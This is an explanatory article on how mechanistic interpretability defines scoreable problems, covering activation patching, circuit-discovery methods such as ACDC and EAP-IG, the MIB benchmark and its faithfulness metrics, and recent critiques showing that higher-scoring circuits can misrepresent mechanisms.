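# Well-defined problems and benchmarks in mechanistic interpretability

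## What makes a problem in mechanistic interpretability well defined?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the resulting computation, and nobody can read it like source code. Understanding the network is the field's goal, but it is not a well-defined research task, because two people can each claim to have done it, offer different explanations, and have no agreed way to settle who is right. Researchers have therefore defined narrower problems, where it is possible to tell that an attempt has failed.

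### Components, circuits and features

A neural network is a very large arithmetic expression. Its weights are constants set during training, and its activations are the intermediate results, which change with each input. Most current work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a block of simple units (neurons) that transforms the information at each position. Each of these components adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats the computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

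A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that supposedly performs a particular task, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. A feature is, roughly, one meaningful element of what the activations represent, such as "this text is in French", and it is often a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron. Researchers do not agree on a more exact definition, so the same direction can be a feature in one paper and only a candidate in another. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to influence the behaviour that goes with it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace of a representation as a feature and use experiments to determine what, if anything, it means.

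To find out what a component does, researchers can ablate it, which means overwriting its activation while the network runs and observing how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes all three practices and reports the objection that zeros and averages can put the network into states that no real input would produce. Activation patching largely avoids this problem by taking the replacement from a chosen counterfactual input, which differs from the original in one controlled respect.

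An activation patching result is always about the difference between two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then reruns the Colosseum sentence with the saved activation substituted at one MLP layer. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that layer handles something about the landmark. Zeroing the layer would be a less specific test, because it would also remove any information the layer carries about the sentence being in English or about a place. If the counterfactual were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would identify components that track the language instead.

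### An AND gate by hand

Suppose a network has two input components, A and B, each holding one bit, and an output unit that computes ReLU(A + B − 1). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit computes AND, because its output is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 for the other three inputs, where A + B − 1 is 0 or −1.

Suppose an experimenter cannot see the formula. She runs the network on (1, 1), gets 1, and patches A with its value from the counterfactual input (0, 1). The output falls to 0. The patching effect is usually measured as the normal output minus the patched output, here 1 − 0 = 1. So the output depends on A, at least when B is 1. But four functions of two bits fit both observations: AND, "copy A", "are the bits equal?" and "A or not B". Patching B alone, from (1, 0), also gives 0, which rules out "copy A" and "A or not B". AND and equality still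 fit, and only a run with both bits at 0 can distinguish them.

How much A matters also depends on the value that replaces it, and each of the following three replacements gives a different, valid answer. On the input (1, 1), setting A to zero gives an output of 0. Setting it to its average over the four inputs, 0.5, gives an output of 0.5. Patching it from (1, 0) leaves the output at 1, because A has the same value in both inputs.

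The result also depends on the direction of the patch. If the experimenter starts from (0, 0) and inserts A's value from (1, 1), the output stays at ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the same happens if only B is patched. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, restoring a behaviour with single patches misses the inputs of an AND gate, while breaking it with single patches misses the inputs of an OR gate, because either input is enough to keep the output up. Real language models contain OR-like arrangements, such as backup attention heads that take over when another head fails.

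Even a complete truth table does not determine which mechanism a network uses. A different network could compute D = ReLU(A − B) and then output A − D. It agrees with the original on all four inputs but uses subtraction and an extra unit. Comparing outputs on these inputs cannot distinguish the two networks, so someone has to examine their internals.

### Why "reverse-engineer the network" has no score

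Looking inside a network creates the opposite problem, because too many explanations fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network was small enough to enumerate its circuits, and 85 of them reproduced XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 assignments of logic gates to neurons that were consistent with the activations, giving 45,543 explanations in all. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be implemented. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

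As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues allow that large language models might differ, but they want to see that demonstrated. They also consider the pragmatic reply that several rival explanations may do no harm if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the task from finding the mechanism to finding something that predicts and controls behaviour, for which a success rate is easy to define.

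*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say the same about a valid interpretation. They instead study the smaller question of whether two networks share an interpretation, and give an algorithm that estimates the answer without anyone having to write the interpretation down first.

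### The four parts

A problem is well defined when it states the input, the required form of the answer, a scoring rule and a baseline to beat. For the AND network, the input could be the weights and the four permitted pairs of bits. The answer could be a single Boolean function, scored by the share of pairs on which it matches the network's output. The baseline matters because the answer "always 0" scores 75 per cent. The exact scoring rule also matters. If it tested only the effect of changing the first bit while the second stays at 1, the wrong answer "copy the first bit" would get full marks.

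Researchers can easily leave the form of the answer vague. Joshi and colleagues object to questions such as "What does this head do?" because such questions do not specify the quantity that would answer them. For example, a researcher studying how a chatbot refuses harmful requests could ask whether a layer's activations predict refusal, whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, or whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific harmful prompt that it had answered. Each question requires stronger evidence than the one before. A layer's activations could predict refusal perfectly without influencing it, because something in an earlier layer could cause both.

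Baselines are the part of a problem definition that papers most readily omit. Barez and colleagues complain that many methods have not been adequately compared with simple alternatives, such as random activations or single neurons, and that authors often report carefully selected examples. They recommend starting with a fixed scope and a test suite with clear criteria for success, and choosing baselines before applying the method. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets a similar bar for claims about mechanisms, requiring a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. It says that many current interpretations fall short.

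A well-defined score can still measure the wrong thing. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formalisations may suit other contexts, and that the success thresholds for their own metrics may lack theoretical grounding. It helps to distinguish three uses of a scoring rule. As an optimisation target, it gives a number that a person or program tries to raise. As a benchmark, it ranks different methods on the same models and data. As a definition of success, it specifies what would count as having understood the network. A lookup table of the AND gate's four outputs would predict them perfectly and top any benchmark that scored only those predictions, but it would contain no mechanism.

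*Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a small test of what happens when its own score is optimised. An AI research agent spent about 25.5 hours and $600 trying 78 variants of an interpretability agent. It could test them only on models that make car-purchase decisions without giving an explanation. On those models the best variant reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, against 76.8 for a gradient-based method. On scenarios held back from the search, which are needed to check whether the gain extends beyond the car models, the figures were 80.6 and 78.4. The lead therefore shrank from 5.9 points to 2.2. A smaller lead would be expected if part of the gain were specific to the car models, but each figure has a margin of error of two to four points, so the change could be noise.

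Choosing a definition of success can also reorganise a research programme. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group, adopted the goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* attributes most of the group's progress in 2025 to that choice. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction by an outside reader, contrasts this goal with older slogans such as "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks".

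### From a list of questions to a set of tests

Researchers were writing down open problems before it was common to score solutions to them. In December 2022, Neel Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts for newcomers. He graded the problems from A, which a beginner might finish in a few days to two weeks, to D, for ambitious projects that still needed scoping. A reader soon put them all into a shared spreadsheet so that people could find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. A typical problem is to train a small transformer to sort lists or add five-digit numbers, then work out which algorithm it uses.

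Such problems are concrete, but most have only two of the four parts. They name a network and a question but seldom specify how to score the answer or what it has to beat. Nanda did see that small algorithmic tasks are useful for checking methods, since the correct output is known for every input. But this ground truth covers only the task, and the network may reach the right output by an unexpected route. Nanda had earlier reverse-engineered a small transformer that does modular addition (addition on a clock face), and had not expected it to use Fourier transforms. In July 2024 he added a note calling the list fairly out of date, partly because it doesn't mention sparse autoencoders, by then a leading tool for finding features.

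*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, divides the work into stages: decomposition splits the network into parts, description proposes what each part does, and validation tests the proposal. In the AND example, the experimenter decomposes the network into A, B and the output unit, describes the unit as "are the bits equal?", and discovers at (0, 0) that she was wrong. If she had stopped after patching each input once, she would have published the error. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the field too often mistakes hypotheses for conclusions like this, and they ask for fair baselines and for benchmarks with a known ground truth. Decomposition is the hardest stage to score because they find no satisfying formal definition of a feature, which leaves no way to specify the right parts in advance.

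Six problems now account for much of the measurable work. They differ in how completely the four parts have been filled in.

| Problem | Input | Form of answer | Scoring rule | Typical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the circuit | A network, a task and pairs of inputs | A subset of components and connections | How well the output survives ablation of everything else | A random subset of the same size |
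| Locate the variable | A network and a proposed algorithm | A place in the activations | How often swapping the value there changes the output as the algorithm predicts | Single neurons or random directions |
| Recover the features | A network's activations | A dictionary of directions | Quality of the rebuilt activations, plus tests of use | Single neurons or standard statistical methods |
| Beat sampling | Weights and a distribution of inputs | An estimate of the average output | Error for a given amount of computation | Averaging over random inputs |
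| Explain a small network completely | The weights of a tiny network | A full account of its computation | Disputed | Running the network on every input |
| Help an auditor | A model with a hidden, deliberately trained behaviour | A statement of that behaviour | How often the auditor finds it | The same auditor without the tool |

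## Which parts of a network carry out a given task?

Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of a network, called a circuit, that can carry out one task with the rest of the network ablated. Researchers first did this by hand, then wrote programs to do much of the repetitive work. A public benchmark has ranked these programs since 2025.

### A circuit found by hand

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small does this. The model, released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It gives every possible next word a raw score, or logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The paper measures success by the logit difference, here Mary's logit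 minus John's. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

For counterfactual inputs, they used sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but leaves no obvious answer. They started at the output and looked for heads that affect it directly. To test a head, they replaced its activation only along the direct route to the output and recorded how far the logit difference fell. They called this path patching. They then used the same test to find the heads that influence those heads, and so on back towards the input.

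The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads together provide a second way to detect the repeated name.

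The last two groups, backup name movers and negative name movers, were surprises. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup name movers took over. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

With every other head ablated, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. The analysis covers only attention heads and leaves the MLPs in place, but it was good enough to suggest a way to cause errors. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23 per cent.

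### Pruning one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* observes that researchers on several projects had followed the same steps. They chose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decided how finely to divide the network, and then patched repeatedly until they could remove nothing more. The paper automates the patching with an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

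ACDC works on the edges between components, of which GPT-2 small has about 32,000 at the level of detail the paper uses. The algorithm begins with the whole graph and moves from the output back to the input. For each edge it does the following:

1. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from the counterfactual input.
2. It runs the model and measures how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
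3. If the divergence has grown by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays out for good. Otherwise the edge goes back in.

A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC's agreement with the hand-found IOI circuit depended heavily on the metric used for pruning. It scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One problem with logit difference is that removing a negative name mover head raises it, so ACDC prunes these heads even though the model uses them. The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard, since their discoverers probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones.

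The main drawback is the compute required, because every edge needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). A larger model has more edges, and each pass also takes more compute.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs by estimating what each patch would do. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, write the score of an edge from component u to component v as

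score(u, v) = (a_u − a_u′) · ∂m/∂a_v

Here a_u is u's output on the original input, a_u′ is its output on the counterfactual input, and m is the metric, such as the logit difference. The derivative ∂m/∂a_v is taken with respect to v's input, on the original input. The formula multiplies the change in u's output by this derivative. This is a first-order approximation because it treats m as linear between the two inputs. A positive score means that the edge helps the model give the right answer.

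EAP scores one patch to the AND gate ReLU(A + B − 1) correctly but misses the effect of another. On the input (1, 1), the slope with respect to A is 1, so patching A from 1 to 0 gets a score of (1 − 0) × 1 = 1. This equals the true effect, the normal output minus the patched output. On the input (0, 1), patching A from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the true effect is −1. But at (0, 1) the ReLU is at its corner, where standard software takes the slope to be 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

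EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. In the example, five points could be A = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is 1 at all of them, so the score becomes (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, which is correct. In general,

score = (a − a′) · average over z of the slope at a′ + (z/Z)(a − a′)

where z counts the steps and Z is the number of steps, usually five. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, interpolates only between the two input texts, in the numerical form in which they enter the network, and lets the network compute everything downstream. EAP-IG-activations interpolates at each layer separately, which multiplies the cost by the number of layers.

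After scoring every edge, the researcher keeps the top n. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, so that the circuit also includes edges that harm performance.

### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if it were the only one to change. But edges often matter jointly. For example, removing either a name mover or its backup alone does little. Mask methods therefore search over all the edges together. Each edge gets a number z between 0 and 1, and the receiving component gets the mixture z·a + (1 − z)·a′ of the original and counterfactual activations. Training adjusts all the z values at once to keep the output close to the full model's while bringing as many of the values as possible to 0. The edges whose z is above a cut-off then form the circuit.

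One such method, edge pruning, adds random noise during training, stretches the mask's range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result back to between 0 and 1, so many edges end up with z values of exactly 0 or 1. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this procedure in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Their runs on GPT-2 small took 1,000 training steps with 20 prompts each. A newer mask-training method, *IBCircuit* (2026), tested mainly on GPT-2, adds an information-theoretic term to the training objective.

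The table shows roughly how much compute GPT-2 small needs per batch of prompts. A backward pass computes all the slopes at once.

| Method | What it does | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC or exact edge patching | Patches each edge in turn | 32,000 forward passes |
| EAP | Uses one slope per edge | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Averages the slope over 5 points | 5 forward and backward passes |
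| EAP-IG-activations | Does the same at each of 12 layers | 60 forward and backward passes |
| Edge pruning | Trains a mask on all edges | 1,000 forward and backward passes |

Memory is a constraint, as well as the number of passes. Mueller and colleagues tried a mask method called uniform gradient sampling (UGS), but the larger models in their study would not fit on a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, even with one prompt at a time.

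### The MIB circuit track

Researchers used to test each new method with its own tasks and metrics, which made it hard to tell whether the method improved on earlier ones. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which tests methods on the same models, data and counterfactual inputs. It has one track for circuits and another for locating individual variables, each with a public leaderboard.

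Two of the four tasks, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, were already popular in the field. The other two are multiple-choice questions whose answer appears in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?") and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part. The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. Not every model is used for every task. GPT-2 small, for instance, is used only for IOI, because it gets just 6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right.

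For an IOI prompt in which Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail, the counterfactual input has Bob offer the nail instead. Entrants develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set. For IOI, this set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data. An entrant uploads either a score for every edge or nine circuits, which may contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the network's edges, respectively. If a method selects whole components, all their outgoing edges count towards the limit, which puts it at a disadvantage at small sizes.

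MIB measures the faithfulness of each circuit as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it patched from the counterfactual input, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything patched. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5, the empty circuit's is 0 and the circuit's is 2.8, then f is 0.8. An f of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and an f of 1 means that it matches the full model.

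Comparing methods at a single circuit size would favour some over others, so MIB plots faithfulness, f, against k, the share of edges kept, and computes two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

Suppose two methods produce these invented curves:

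| Share of edges kept (k) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, method P | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| f, method Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The area under each straight segment is its width times its average height. For P, the CPR is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.175. Its CMD uses the distances from 1, which are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, and equals 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.275. Q has a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.05, so it scores worse than P on CPR but better on CMD.

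P's curve rises above 1 because a circuit can do better on the task than the network it came from. In IOI, a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers favours "Mary" more strongly than GPT-2 small does. During one early ACDC run, the partial network's logit difference reached 5.0, against 3.55 for the full model. If the empty circuit's value was near 0, f was about 1.4. CPR therefore has no upper limit, and a very high value is a sign that the circuit exaggerates the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what it does badly.

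CPR and CMD are also measured on separate circuits. The circuits for CPR use the edges with the highest scores, while those for CMD use the edges with the largest absolute scores. One method can therefore have a CMD near 0 and a CPR near 2, which no single curve could produce.

Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because half of the horizontal axis covers circuits with 50 to 100 per cent of the edges and only a hundredth covers those with less than 1 per cent. Random circuits, for example, get a CPR of 0.25 on GPT-2 IOI, which equals the area under a curve that stays at 0 until half the edges are included and then rises in a straight line to 1. The IOI circuit found by hand has 1,041 of about 32,000 edges, or about 3 per cent, so it would fall in a region that hardly affects either score.

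EAP-IG-inputs did best on average in Mueller and colleagues' comparison. Exact edge patching should have done at least as well, since EAP only approximates it. It led on GPT-2 IOI, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain some of the gap. They also point out that the effects of individual edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

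### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods into three ensembles. The parallel ensemble averages the scores that EAP and the two forms of EAP-IG give to each edge. The sequential ensemble uses the EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for edge pruning. Mask values have no sign, so the team had to determine afterwards whether each edge helps or hurts, using either the original scores or the slope of the metric with respect to the mask. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

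In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), Nikankin, Arad and colleagues at the Technion kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they used them to select edges. Several of the team had also worked on MIB. They recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the training data and found that 9.1 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 IOI had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. They dropped edges whose sign was unreliable and reserved a set proportion of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores.

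The third change was to how edges are assembled into a circuit. The usual greedy procedure starts at the output and keeps adding the best edge that connects to the circuit so far. Nikankin and colleagues replaced it with an integer program, which finds the set of edges with the highest total score, subject to a limit on the number of edges and a requirement that no component in the circuit be a dead end.

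The third team, Brunello and colleagues, used a method called Isolating Path Effects (IPE) to score whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

The next table compares scores for GPT-2 small on IOI, all from the private test set.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| EAP | 1.26 | 0.03 |
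| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 0.03 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.39 | 0.01 |
| Integer program with sign filtering and reserved positive edges | 1.89 | 0.02 |
| IPE | 2.24 | 0.02 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 0.02 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 0.03 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 |

The best CPR rose from 1.89 for the standard baseline to 2.43 for the hybrid ensemble. Arad and colleagues list the baseline as 1.85, which matches its score on the public test set, so the gain looks slightly larger in their table. The hybrid also scores about the same as exact edge patching, with a small fraction of the passes.

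The gains elsewhere were smaller. Mondorf and colleagues entered only three combinations of model and task. In Qwen-2.5, the hybrid raised CPR from 1.73 to 1.88 on IOI and from 1.15 to 1.19 on multiple-choice questions, while the parallel ensemble's CPR fell to 0.79 on the multiple-choice questions. The hybrid's circuits were better than the baseline's at promoting the right answer but no closer to the full model's behavior, with an average CMD of 0.03 for both.

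In early experiments, the integer program found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the greedy procedure did, but the circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are not accurate enough measures of the edges' true importance for a better selection method to help much. In their own tests on public data, the integer program with sign filtering raised CPR on GPT-2 IOI from 2.49 to 2.51 and on Qwen-2.5 IOI from 2.27 to 2.51, but lowered it on Gemma-2 IOI from 5.62 to 5.45. These numbers are on a different scale from the leaderboard's and can only be compared with each other. The integer program also becomes impractical as the number of edges grows.

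IPE was the least consistent entry. It did well on GPT-2 IOI, but its CPR on Qwen-2.5 IOI was 0.35, barely above random. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner overall, and note that nobody has yet compared the methods' running times.

### Circuit benchmarks in 2026

Researchers have continued to test methods on MIB's circuit track. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient step in MIB's two strongest baselines with RelP, a different way of propagating gradients back through the model, which isolates the effect of that step.

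Scores from different papers are not always comparable, even when the prompts are the same. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses MIB's IOI prompts and reports results close to those of the gradient methods. But for EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2 small, it reports a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03, while MIB reports 1.85 and 0.03. The scores in *Circuit Fingerprints* add up to 1, as they always do when f never rises above 1. The most likely explanation is that the paper measured both scores on the same circuits, without building a separate set to maximise CPR.

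The range of tasks has hardly widened since 2022, mainly because each task needs counterfactual inputs. IOI is convenient because replacing one name removes the answer and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. An ordinary question-and-answer dataset has no such swap, so someone has to construct a matching counterfactual for every item. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that brings the search methods together, identifies this as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to its standard tasks.

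## Does a high faithfulness score mean the mechanism has been found?

Circuit benchmarks rank methods by faithfulness. This makes sense only if a circuit with a higher score also better explains how the network does the task. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives several reasons to doubt that it does. A higher-scoring circuit sometimes reproduces the model's answers less well than a lower-scoring one, and very different circuits can score equally well on the same behaviour.

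### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits that were the same size and meant for the same task. They measured each circuit in two ways. F is a faithfulness score, the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's on 100 validation prompts. Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, including its mistakes. (For the year-completion task, Greater-Than, Q is the share of valid completions.) If B is the circuit with the better Q and W the one with the worse, they call the pair misranked when

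Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

Because the circuits are equally large, W's lower Q cannot come from having fewer components.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the only possible answers are "Mary" and "John", and the model and two circuits give "Mary" these probabilities:

| | Full model | Circuit B | Circuit W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
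| Answers that match the model | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average KL divergence | | 0.12 | 0.002 |

W follows the model's probabilities much more closely, but on the second prompt its probability falls just on the wrong side of one half. Some misranking is therefore a disagreement between two reasonable measures, and in this example one could argue that W is the better circuit. Geng and colleagues accept that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer. They wanted to know how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score gives worse answers, and how much worse those answers are.

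They used 14 tasks. Four come from pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, completing a Python docstring and forming an acronym. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small networks with known mechanisms. The first experiment used no discovery method. The researchers took the known or published circuit for each task and replaced some of its components, from just one up to 75 per cent, with components from outside the circuit. They then scored the edited circuits with resampling, which replaces activations with those from another prompt. Resampling misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of circuit pairs in the pretrained models, depending on the task, and 0.7 to 16.3 per cent in InterpBench. With zero ablation, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent, and the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair was on average 25.5 points worse on Q.

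In the second experiment, they ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared each method's circuits with one another. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the edges. The table gives the results with resampling.

| Method | Misranked pairs, pretrained models | Average loss in Q when misranked | Misranked pairs, InterpBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 7.2% |
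| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 8.4% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 16.2% |

Although the rates are high, the losses are small. For three of the four pretrained-model tasks, Q is calculated from 300 answers (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement activations). One percentage point is therefore three answers, so some of the reversals could be noise. Changing the faithfulness metric made little difference. Across all four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0 per cent of the pretrained-model pairs, logit difference 16.4 per cent and probability difference 17.6 per cent.

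### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these reversals to the ablation itself, through an effect they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs that they would not receive in the intact model.

In the AND gate, for example, a circuit could keep A and the output unit but ablate B. This circuit outputs 0 on every input if B is replaced with 0, and copies A if B is replaced with 1. A circuit can therefore score well because of the replacement values chosen.

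Miller and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that the choice of ablation affects faithfulness scores. Geng and colleagues tried to reverse wrong rankings by undoing part of the ablation. They selected 100 pairs from the discovery outputs. Each pair differed in Q by at least half a point and was misranked on both sets of prompts. The team left the circuits unchanged but restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random choices of connections on the validation prompts, then checked the successful ones on the test prompts.

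In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one choice corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore signals to about 5 per cent of the eligible receiving components, typically a single component with 17 incoming connections.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores best. It doesn't show that restoring signals would improve rankings in general, because the researchers chose persistent failures and allowed themselves many attempts at each. The restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not have computed. Geng and colleagues therefore offer restoration as a diagnostic, not as a new score.

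The study's behavioural standard has a similar weakness. Q is also measured with everything outside the circuit resampled from other prompts, so context distortion affects Q as well as F. A circuit can also match the model's answers through a different mechanism. The study therefore shows that faithfulness often disagrees with a second, reasonable test of behaviour, but not that B is closer than W to the real mechanism. The InterpBench results come closer to showing this, because the real mechanism is known. In one InterpBench task, zero ablation misranked 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the known mechanism and an edited circuit, with an average loss of 61 points. Resampling, which is closer to MIB's method, misranked only 1.1 per cent of the same comparisons.

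### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even without context distortion, a faithfulness score might not determine a unique circuit. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper from the group that counted the explanations of the XOR network, argues that the answers to most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable, and gives an example small enough to check by hand.

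A network copies an input bit X to two components, A and B, and outputs "A or B", which always equals X. We can score each possible circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all output X, so all three are perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. The network is symmetrical in A and B, so neither more data nor a rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

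A different experiment can distinguish these circuits. If the experimenter sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} doesn't include A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. But here the experimenter already knew where the two redundant routes were. In a large network, redundant routes may depend on the context, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

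Méloux and colleagues also found this kind of redundancy beyond logic gates, in a larger network they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where 3,209 worked.

### How much circuits change from run to run

Researchers cannot enumerate the circuits in a language model, but they can run a discovery method repeatedly and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B on the IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks. They drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling its examples with replacement (bootstrapping) and ran the discovery method on each.

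The researchers compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 edges each means about 72 shared edges. Circuits were more stable when the researchers generated fresh data (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80).

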